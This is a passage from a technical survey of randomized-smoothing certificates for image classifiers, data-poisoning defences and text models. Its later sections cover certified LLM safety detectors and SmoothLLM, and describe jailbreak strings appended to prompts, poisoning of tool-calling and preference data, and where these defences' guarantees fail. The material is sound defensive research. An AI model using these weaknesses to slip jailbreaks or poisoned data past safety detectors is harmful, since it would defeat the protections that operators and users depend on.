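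Their main theorem gives a Euclidean radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d leaves 0.02σ per value, regardless of image size. With a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, that is about 2.5 steps per value, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary certificate on the 224-by-224 image.

The theorem assumes that the base classifier gives the correct label almost everywhere in a ball of radius about σ√d around the image. If the second noise distribution is supported only on this ball, the correct label has probability 1 under it. When the image is perturbed by a distance of 0.02σ√d, at least half of the original noise still falls inside the ball, so the correct label still has the majority.

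The theorem uses generalized Gaussian noise, whose length varies much more than that of ordinary Gaussian noise. In high dimensions, the length of ordinary Gaussian noise is almost always close to σ√d, so nearly all of it lies near the edge of the ball, and a change proportional to √d pushes it out. Li and colleagues prove that without the generalized Gaussian noise, no certification method achieves a radius proportional to √d under their assumption.

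Sampling can't confirm that a label has probability exactly 1. Even if 100,000 samples all give the correct label, the 99.9% confidence bound allows errors in about 0.007% of the noise, and in the worst case those errors fall where they reduce the radius most. In simulations by Li and colleagues, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d, although the radius remained larger than the ordinary one.

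Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, varied the exponent in the noise formula. A smaller exponent improves the constant in the √d bound when the assumption about the ball holds, but a larger exponent works better for real classifiers, which don't satisfy the assumption well. The practical gains therefore seem to come from something other than what the theorem describes. Double sampling removes the obstacle under its assumption, but in practice it has so far only eased the problem.

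### The gradient of the smoothed classifier

The label probabilities of a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise change very smoothly with the input. In 2020, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proved in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that all the derivatives of these probabilities at one image determine the probabilities at every other image. Someone who knew every derivative could calculate exactly where the top label keeps more than half of the probability. The impossibility theorems therefore don't extend to certificates that use derivatives.

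In practice, the method uses only the first derivative, or gradient. For Euclidean changes, it needs only the gradient's length, and the gain is limited. At a label probability of 0.9, the radius rises from the ordinary 1.28σ to at most 1.64σ, which occurs when the gradient is zero. At 0.99, it rises from 2.33σ to at most 2.58σ. These limits don't depend on the number of pixels.

For per-value changes, the method needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and estimating this sum takes a number of samples proportional to d. Mohapatra and colleagues consider this impractical, so they still divide the Euclidean radius by √d. The exception is a demonstration on small images, which used 4 million samples per image and showed a small improvement. In theory the obstacle is gone, but using the gradient alone hardly reduces it.

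*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) also derives a larger radius, using a Lipschitz constant for the base classifier. Calculating that constant exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, and bounds that are quick to compute can be very loose. The radius is also Euclidean, so protecting against per-value changes still requires dividing it by √d.

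### Splitting or reducing the image

Blum and colleagues suggested, as future work, compressing images to fewer dimensions before smoothing. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each image into two sub-images. One diagonal of each 2-by-2 block of pixels goes into the first sub-image, and the other diagonal goes into the second. Each sub-image has its own noise and its own classifier, and the predicted label is the one with the highest total probability across the two classifiers.

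If the correct label has probability p on both halves, the certified radius is √2 · σΦ⁻¹(p), which is √2 times the ordinary radius. To flip the label, the lengths of the changes to the two halves must add up to at least 2σΦ⁻¹(p). The shortest overall change that meets this condition is split equally between the halves, and the Pythagorean theorem gives its length. The radius can exceed the ordinary one because the base classifier is restricted so that each part receives only half of the image. This gain disappears if the halves are much harder to recognize than the whole.

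Xia and colleagues say that the limit on the Euclidean radius falls as 1/√d, and that splitting the input slows the decline. However, in their plot of this limit, the noise also falls as 1/√d. If the noise level σ and the label probabilities are fixed, the Euclidean radius stays constant and only the per-value radius falls. Splitting the input into two equal halves makes the per-value radius √2 times larger, but it still falls as 1/√d. Using more parts could increase this factor, but each part's classifier would have to recognize the image from fewer pixels.

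Despite its name, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is a different method. It lets the noise level vary between images, so that some can have small, accurate certificates and others large ones. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and radius, but the certificate is valid only if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region, so the division by √d remains.

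## Certificates computed on image benchmarks

Nobody can calculate a large neural network's exact label probabilities under noise, so a certificate for a real image depends on an estimate from a limited number of noisy copies and has a small chance of being wrong.

### From a theorem to a radius for one image

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
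2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Use this count to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, output the candidate with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing those copies would bias the estimate upward.

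The lower bound comes from a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the candidate came up k times in n copies, the bound is the probability at which a count of k or more would occur 0.1% of the time. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, writes it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which most statistical software can calculate.

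If the candidate comes up 99,000 times in 100,000, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly below the 2.33σ for a known probability of 0.99. If it comes up 990 times in 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 1.98σ.

### The ceiling from sampling

The radius stays finite even if every copy gets the same label. If a label has probability p, all n copies get it with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is the value for which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 copies, this bound is about 0.99993.

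No valid method can get a higher bound from the same count. If one did, and the true probability lay between 0.99993 and that higher bound, all 100,000 copies would agree more than 0.1% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time they did.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
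| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies raises the upper limit by only about half a σ. Adding more noise also raises the limit, but it makes the images harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each photograph with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, so their 500 test photographs would take about 15 hours one after another. Outputting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

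An attacker can exploit this abstention rule because the certificate guarantees only that the top label stays ahead within the radius, possibly by very little. If only two labels receive votes, the rule outputs a label only when it gets at least 67 of 100 votes, so an attacker who brings the top label's probability close to one half can make the system abstain most of the time. Certifying that the label's probability stays above a higher threshold would prevent this. For example, a label with probability 0.99 keeps a probability of at least 0.8 under alterations of up to 1.48σ, and at 0.8 it almost always gets at least 67 votes.

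### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These are the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise σ, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The noise level in the third row must be a mistake. With 100,000 copies, noise of 0.50 can't certify a radius above 1.91. The 19% presumably comes from the classifier with noise of 1.00, whose accuracy without an attack is 44%.

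*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives certified accuracies from 2026 for two smoothed classifiers, both with σ = 0.5. One is again a ResNet-50. The other removes most of the noise with a diffusion model, then classifies the cleaned image with BEiT-L, a large vision transformer. The denoiser counts as part of the base classifier.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
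|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2,000 copies | 53.6% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| Denoiser and BEiT-L, 10,000 copies | 55.2% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

At radius 0.5, the 2026 pipeline is less than three percentage points above the 2019 result. Its advantage is clearer at larger radii, since it certifies almost as many photographs at 0.75 as the 2019 classifier did at 0.5. The two papers used different test samples, so small differences mean little. The 2026 experiments were designed to test a certificate that needs less computation, not to set a record, so other systems may do better.

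Some networks have deterministic certificates, which need no sampling and have no failure probability. At a radius of 0.14, the 2026 network LipNeXt-2B certifies 41.2% of ImageNet photographs, up from 35.0% for a comparable 2023 network. The smoothed ResNet-50 reaches 56.1% at that radius but needs 2,000 model runs per image.

### A cheap proxy with an average guarantee

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the costly certificate with a simple test called ProxC. It adds noise to the image once, runs the classifier and approves the image if the confidence is above a threshold. Setting the threshold takes 200 to 500 unlabeled calibration images:

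1. Run the full certificate on each calibration image. The images that pass can't cause false approvals, because no attack within the radius can flip their labels.
2. Add noise once to each image that failed, and record the classifier's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that would approve few enough of these failed images.

The target in the third step has to be stricter than the permitted error rate, because an attacker can raise an image's chance of approval by up to the limit given by the half-space argument. With σ = 0.5 and a permitted error rate of 5%, false approvals during calibration must stay below 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, below 0.4% for 0.5 and below 0.08% for 0.75. The method also counts one extra false approval to allow for the unseen test image. With 500 calibration images, the rate therefore can't go below 1 in 501, or 0.2%, which probably explains why the paper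 has no result for this version at radius 0.75.

For the ResNet-50, the proxy keeps most of the certified accuracy at small radii but loses a lot at larger ones:

| Radius | Full certificate | Proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

Approval by the proxy takes one model run instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. A more cautious system could run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this takes 829 runs on average and approves slightly more images than the full certificate alone, but up to 5% of images may still be false approvals.

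Increasing the calibration to 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image makes larger radii possible. For the denoiser pipeline at radius 0.75, 38.9% of images pass with this calibration, compared with 59.8% under the full certificate.

An approval no longer proves anything about the individual image. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all images are both approved and flipped. At radius 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of images, so the guarantee would still hold if one in six approved images had flipped. The error rate can also be higher for particular categories. Because the average is taken over random choices of calibration images, the rate for a single calibration can exceed 5%. In one experiment the measured rate was 5.8%.

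Kalita and Singh's calibrated cutoff, described earlier, also gives an average guarantee, but it covers only six mild alterations, whereas ProxC covers every alteration within the radius. Both assume that the original images come from the same source as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit could favor the kinds that the proxy handles badly.

### When the whole population of images shifts

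A change of camera or lighting may alter all the images a system receives, some slightly and some a lot. A certificate with a fixed radius doesn't cover images that change by more than that radius. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds how far average accuracy can fall.

The size of the shift is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new populations of images. Each way of pairing the old images with the new ones gives an average distance within pairs, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest such average. Here, paired images must also have the same true label.

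The classifier adds noise to each input once and outputs whatever label the base classifier gives, without a vote. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the noisy versions of two images a distance d apart. If ψ is increasing and concave, meaning that it never gets steeper, then a shift with Wasserstein distance ε changes the average accuracy by at most ψ(ε). The proof is short:

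1. Take a pairing with an average distance of at most ε.
2. For a pair at distance d, the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d), by the data-processing inequality.
3. The average accuracy therefore changes by at most the average of ψ(d) over all pairs.
4. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the change is at most ψ(ε).

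With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, so an average shift of 0.1σ can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and an average shift of 0.5σ by at most 20.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They applied the noise to a few settings, such as hue, instead of to individual pixels:

- **Hue:** They rotated all the hues in an image by a random angle, drawn from the full circle. An earlier hue rotation makes no difference to the result, so ψ is zero. The certified accuracy is 87.9% for a hue shift of any size.
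- **Color balance:** They kept one randomly chosen color channel, rescaled it and set the other two to zero. This removes any change in the relative strength of red, green and blue, and the certified accuracy is 87.1%, again for any size of shift.
- **Brightness and saturation:** They drew two random settings between 0 and a. The bound is then ε/a, where ε is the average shift in these settings. With a = 12, one of the values they used, each unit of shift costs at most 8.3 percentage points.

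The first two results are so strong because the noise destroys the information that the shift could change. Both results cover only shifts of exactly that form, applied to the whole image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that weather, for example, can't be described by a few settings like these.

Certifying the whole population took about 100,000 samples and 25 seconds, and labeling an image takes a single model run. But the guarantee doesn't protect any particular label. With an average shift of 0.1σ, an attacker could move 10% of images by σ each and leave the rest unchanged, which could lower the probability of a correct answer on a moved image by as much as 38 percentage points. Labels can also change without lowering average accuracy, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

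The theorem also applies when the training images are the altered ones. Some tools make small changes to photographs before publication so that models trained on them will fail on ordinary photographs. If these changes average at most ε in size, a noise-adding classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs is at most ψ(ε) below its accuracy on fresh altered ones. Kumar and colleagues had to assume that the tool alters each photograph independently, but the original attack does not alter them independently.

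### Tampering with the training data

Most certificates against data poisoning treat the whole training process as the base classifier. Each sample then requires training a model instead of classifying one noisy copy of an input, so sampling takes far more compute.

Rose and Oprea train each model on a random sample of the training data, with noise added to every sampled image. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 training images, each by a Euclidean length of at most σ, and each model sees 50 random images. The number of altered images in a sample then has a binomial distribution:

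| Altered images in the sample | Probability | TV after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.52 |
| 3 or more | 0.014 | at least 0.61 |

The TVs, weighted by their probabilities, sum to about 0.165, so a gap above 0.33 guarantees the label. Sampling without noise would require a gap above 0.79, because a single altered image in the sample could have any effect. Noise without sampling would give no guarantee, because the 100 alterations together have a length of 10σ, which makes the TV almost 1.

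In one experiment, Rose and Oprea trained models to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker could alter both training images and the test image, changing each by a vector of length up to 1. With 2% of the training images altered, their method had a certified accuracy of over 45%. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise without sampling, gave no useful guarantees when more than 0.5% were altered.

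This clearly improves on RAB, but the certified accuracy is low for a task with two labels. A classifier that always predicted "one" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% however much data the attacker changed. The method also requires a lot of computation because it trains 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gets its randomness from DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on every step and adds noise to the step. For each ε, let δ(ε) be the smallest δ for which the privacy condition holds. A label with probability p_A keeps its lead over a runner-up with probability p_B if

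max over ε of e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is a lower bound on the top label's new probability, and the second is a lower bound on one minus the runner-up's new probability. Setting ε to zero in both recovers the basic guarantee, and other values of ε can only improve the result.

The paper also combines noise on the test image with voting by models trained on separate parts (shards) of the data. If an attacker compromises R of N shards, and the total variation distance (TV) between the noisy original and noisy altered test images is t, the combined TV is R/N + (1 − R/N) · t. With 10 of 100 shards compromised and t = 0.1, the combined TV is 0.19, so the top label's lead over the runner-up must exceed twice that, or 0.38.

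On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, the privacy-based method certified more than earlier calculations that used Rényi divergence. According to the paper, one of those calculations ignored how several changed examples can add up within a training step. The privacy-based method still needs many trained models, and its noise lowers accuracy.

Pure shard voting needs no noise, and its certificates have no failure probability. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied it to a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes protects the top choice against k changed examples if each change affects only one shard.

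The median certificate covered 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is the most that 500 votes can certify, so all 500 models must have agreed on at least half of the requests. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 for one model. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times as fast, but its accuracy was 54% and its median certificate covered 163 examples.

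Shard voting can also help against attacks larger than its certificate covers. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker tampered with 10% of the data used to align language models with human preferences. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. A certificate from 20 votes covers at most nine changed examples, far fewer than the attack used, so it does not guarantee the protection observed here.

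### Whether certificates make a system secure

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate can apply to a wrong label or to the label of an image that an attacker has already altered. The first problem is clear on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, the denoiser pipeline certifies 68.4% of photographs, but only 51.6% are both certified and correctly classified, so about a quarter of its certificates are for wrong labels.

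Suppose a system receives an altered image and certifies it with radius r. If the attacker moved the image by less than r, the original lies within the certified region, so the attack did not change the label. The certificate can't show that the attacker stayed within this limit, or that the original label was right.

*Position* argues that certificates may also help attackers by showing which regions are not worth searching, and recommends showing them only to trusted users. There is some evidence that the radius is a useful guide for attackers. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified photographs, they changed the predicted label of 17% within 1.5 times the radius and 53% within twice the radius. But the guarantee inside the radius covers every attack, including one that uses the certificate, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the radius anyway.

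The paper is right that certified regions are often too small to cover all the changes people can't see. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 color image, alters each value by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The paper is also right that an attacker can switch to a kind of change the certificate doesn't measure well, such as a rotation. The hue and color results show that certificates for other kinds of change are possible, but each one needs its own noise and proof.

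The remaining criticisms concern practice. *Position* asks for better comparisons of how much computation methods require. The 2026 work on proxies counts model runs for several methods, although their guarantees differ. *Position* also criticizes researchers for repeatedly testing on the same few datasets. The image results above still come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the tool-calling experiment is a step toward realistic use. None of these experiments addresses the paper's call for secure, audited code. A mistake in the random number generator or in the rounding could invalidate a certificate even if the theorem is correct.

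*Position* warns that the word "guarantee" may make users complacent about a partial defense, leaving them less safe than they think. This is plausible, but the paper supports it by analogy with differential privacy, not with a study of people who use certificates. Publishing the share of certified labels that are wrong, along with the radius and type of change covered, would make this misunderstanding less likely.

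## Certificates computed for text and prompts

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. A word has no such nearby values, so noise for text has to change whole words, tokens or characters. Edits can also change a text's length. Inserting a word at the start of a review moves every later word to a new position, whereas adding noise to an image leaves every pixel in place.

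Most text certificates use one of three kinds of noise. Masking replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder, random replacement swaps them for other words from the vocabulary, and deletion removes them and closes the gaps. The voting works as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

### The masking certificate

Suppose a text has n words, the noise leaves k of them visible, and an attacker replaces r of the n words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, bound the effect on the label distribution with a counting argument:

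1. Choose the same k positions at random in both texts.
2. If none of these positions holds an altered word, the two masked copies are identical and get the same label.
3. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid every altered word.
4. The labels therefore differ with probability at most 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

The probability that a masked copy shows an altered word is also the exact total variation distance (TV) between the masked copies of the original and altered texts, because a copy that shows an altered word can't come from the original. If a text has 50 words, 2 of them altered, and each copy shows 5, the probability that a copy shows neither altered word is (45 × 44)/(50 × 49), or about 0.81. The TV is about 0.19, so the gap must be above 0.38. With two labels, the top label needs a probability above 0.69. As with uniform noise on images, the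 basic guarantee is essentially exact here.

For a 50-word text and two labels, the number of visible words makes a large difference:

| Visible words | Probability needed, one altered word | Probability needed, two altered words | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 14 words |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 6 words |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 3 words |
| 20 | 0.90 | impossible | 1 word |
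| 25 | impossible | impossible | none |

If masking leaves half of the words visible, a single altered word appears in half of the masked copies, and even a unanimous vote can't certify the label against that change. Masking therefore has to hide most of the text.

Replacing tokens at random gives nearly the same certificates as masking them. Suppose the noise replaces each token with probability β, choosing evenly among the other tokens in a vocabulary of V. If two prompts differ in one token, the TV between their noised versions is 1 − β − β/(V − 1). With 50,257 tokens, the last term is close to zero, so the TV is almost equal to 1 − β, the TV for masking each token with probability β. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove that random replacement never certifies less than masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V and the label has the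 same probability under both kinds of noise. The two certificates converge as the vocabulary grows.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to a language model that either refuses a prompt or complies. Their method blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens, so the visible ones keep their positions, and it never hides the operator's own instructions. But the paper's condition for certifying a label is wrong. If P is the probability that no altered token is visible, the gap between the labels' vote shares has to exceed 2 − 2P, while the paper requires only 1 − 2P. With 5 of 50 tokens visible, the paper's threshold is negative for up to six altered tokens, so it would certify a label with 51% of the votes against six changes, even though two changes can move 19% of the votes and overturn that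 label. Radii calculated from this condition can be far too large.

### CluCERT's stability factor

Masked text is hard to classify, which lowers the top label's probability and shrinks the radius. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this in three steps. First, a language model keeps only the most important words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms instead of placeholders. Finally, it groups the resulting sentences by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group.

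They also relax the condition for a certificate, requiring the gap to exceed 2γ · TV instead of 2 · TV. The "stability factor" γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest probability, over all texts and permitted alterations, that a copy showing an altered word gets a different label. The theorem is correct with this definition but gains nothing for a classifier that always gives the same text the same label. For such a classifier, the probability for any particular copy is either 0 or 1, so γ equals 1 if even one alteration changes one label.

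In practice, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the top label's estimated probability. The top label can only lose votes it already has, so its loss is at most the TV multiplied by the label's share of the votes among copies that show an altered position. They assume that this share is about the same as the label's share among all copies. An attacker can break that assumption by altering the words that the label depends on.

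Suppose there are two labels, the top label has a probability of 0.65, and the TV is 0.19. The gap is 0.30 and the relaxed threshold is 2 × 0.65 × 0.19, or about 0.25, so the method certifies the label. But if every copy that shows one of the two altered positions voted for the top label, altering those words could lower its probability to 0.46, below the other label's 0.54. With more than two labels, the runner-up can also gain votes from third labels, which the estimate does not account for.

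The proof needs hidden words to have no influence on the copy, but looking up a synonym requires knowing the word it replaces. Filtering by meaning also depends on the input, so an altered word can affect which copies count.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier and 1,000 copies per text, Wang and colleagues report average CluCERT radii of 1.58 words for short reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematics problems. Plain masking gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The improvements may reflect a more stable classifier, but the CluCERT radii aren't proven certificates. For two labels, a valid version without the synonyms and filtering could measure the top label's share for each possible set of altered positions and use the largest share. With two alterations in 50 words, there are 1,225 pairs of positions, and the confidence bounds would have to account for all of them.

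### Edits that change the length

Masking can't certify insertions in this way, because a masked copy still shows the text's length and the position of each visible word. Deletion hides both, so "The food was great" and "The food was really great" can both become "food great".

If the noise deletes each word independently with probability p and an attacker inserts r words, the noise removes all the inserted words with probability pʳ. The remaining text then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original, so the total variation distance between the two noisy texts is at most 1 − pʳ. The same bound covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements, because the noise can delete every word the two texts don't share.

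With p = 0.9, the TV bound is 0.47 for six edits and 0.52 for seven, so six is the largest radius this bound can certify, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000. Yet a long text can usually lose a larger share of its words and still be easy to classify.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this by raising the deletion rate with length. In the main version, the rate is the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k/length, so a long text keeps k words on average. For one set of film reviews, the minimum was 90% and k was 23. A 1,000-word review then loses 97.7% of its words on average, which raises the ceiling from 6 replaced words to 29.

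A variable deletion rate makes the proof harder. An inserted word changes the text's length and therefore the rate, so the two distributions can differ even after the noise has removed that word. Huang and colleagues group the shortened copies by the number of words left and find the worst classifier by filling the groups in order, much as in the discrete image certificates. They do this for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius.

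They tested a fixed deletion rate of 90%, AdaptDel, and AdaptDel+, which chooses the number of words to keep separately for each range of lengths. All three use a RoBERTa language model trained on shortened texts. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, followed by the average certified radius in words. (One of the paper's tables mislabels two datasets, and the names below follow its other results.)

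| Dataset | No noise | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The averages count misclassified texts as zero. On the last two datasets, the fixed-rate method's radius is close to its maximum of six, and AdaptDel+ more than doubles that radius by deleting more. Deletion also makes the copies shorter and faster to classify. With 5,000 copies per text, AdaptDel took 2 to 4 seconds per text, while masking took 9 to 15.

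### Certified safety detectors

A safety detector labels a request as safe or unsafe before a language model answers it. Chen and colleagues built detectors by asking existing models, including GPT-4o, for a one-word verdict. They added noise to each request, used a second language model to repair the text, and ran the detector on the result. For each of 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, they classified a million noisy copies.

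With random replacement, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens, which can be anywhere in the request. A token may be only part of a word, and the certificate doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Under noise that changes characters, the same detector had an average radius of 3.84, measured in replaced characters rather than tokens.

The radius of 2.02 is only possible because the detector doesn't use a majority vote. It counts a request as unsafe if the base detector flags at least 0.0046% of the noisy copies. The noise changes only 10% of the tokens, so an altered token usually stays visible. For masking at this rate, the guaranteed share of flagged copies after d replacements is

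p − (1 − 0.1^d)

where p is the share before them. If the detector flags 99.9% of the copies of the original request, the guarantee after two replacements is only 0.9%. A majority vote would have no certificate even for one replacement, since the guaranteed share can't exceed 10%.

Averaged over three detectors, the radius depends heavily on this threshold:

| Share of copies needed to flag a request | Masking | Random replacement |
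|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 tokens | 1.63 tokens |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

The lowest threshold comes from tests on harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, the 99% confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.0046%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so these tests don't give an independent false-alarm rate.

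With such a low threshold, a request just above it would trigger about one flag in 22,000 copies, so a system would need to check 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing one. A system that checked only a few copies could miss a harmful request that has a valid certificate. The whole set of certifications took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

Longer requests don't remove the limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times, the average masking radius for a Llama-3-8B detector rose from 1.82 to 3.94 tokens. The radius can't exceed 4 tokens at this noise level, because the guaranteed share with five altered tokens is at most 0.001%, which is below the threshold.

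A detector that reads both text and images needs a joint certificate. Suppose it takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input and flags 90% of them. After a two-word change with a TV of 0.19, it still flags at least 71%, and after an image change with a TV of 0.38, at least 52%. Together the changes have a TV of 0.50, which lowers the guaranteed share to 40%, too few for a majority. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* proves that separate certificates can't simply be combined in general, and derives an exact certificate for both changes together. It orders the noisy copies by their joint density ratio, so the worst-case region can depend on both the words and the image.

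### SmoothLLM's guarantee

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence from another group, also uses noise and voting, but its guarantee doesn't come from a gap and a bound on TV. It protects a language model against prompts with an added string of characters meant to obtain an answer the model would normally refuse to give. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fixed percentage of characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse or comply.

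The guarantee assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that it always stops working once at least k of its characters change. The probability that the string fails is then at least the probability that k or more changes fall within it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give the example of a 240-character prompt that contains a 100-character added string. Randomly changing 10% of the prompt changes 24 characters, about 10 of them in the string, and at least six fall in the string with probability 0.98. If k is 6, each changed copy of the prompt therefore has at least a 98% chance of making the string fail, and a majority vote over independent copies is even more reliable.

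A masking certificate assumes nothing about the altered prompt except the number of changes, because it allows for the worst possible classifier. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead depends on how fragile the string is, which nobody can know in advance for a new string. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) likewise notes that certificates of this type guarantee nothing if their assumption fails, and that the outcome then depends on the underlying model.

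Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on two language models with seven billion parameters each. The added strings became less effective as more characters changed, but their success rate didn't drop to zero. In one fit for Llama 2, it was

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which is about 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one, under which the string still works with probability at most ε after at least k changes. This multiplies the lower bound for one copy by 1 − ε. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.98 to 0.93, and a vote over ten independent copies still succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

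This is more realistic, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra's method of estimating ε has a weakness. The formula needs a limit for each string, but they measure the average attack success rate over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the other 95% always fail. The average attack success rate is then 5%, but voting does nothing against the resistant strings, so the defence succeeds 95% of the time, not 99.9%. They also warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other models or kinds of altered prompt.

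### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy the noise costs depends on how much of the text the classifier needs. Huang and colleagues varied AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate, with these results for accuracy and average radius:

| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp ratings | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%, 0.16 words | 98.2%, 0.53 words |
| 80% | 63.1%, 0.61 words | 98.0%, 3.20 words |
| 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 words | 97.7%, 6.25 words |
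| 95% | 48.4%, 1.41 words | 97.7%, 11.58 words |

An email usually contains many signs that it is spam, so a few remaining words are enough to classify it, while telling a three-star review from a four-star one may depend on a single phrase. For the Yelp ratings, accuracy is almost 20 percentage points lower at the 95% rate than at the 50% rate, and the average radius is little more than one word larger.

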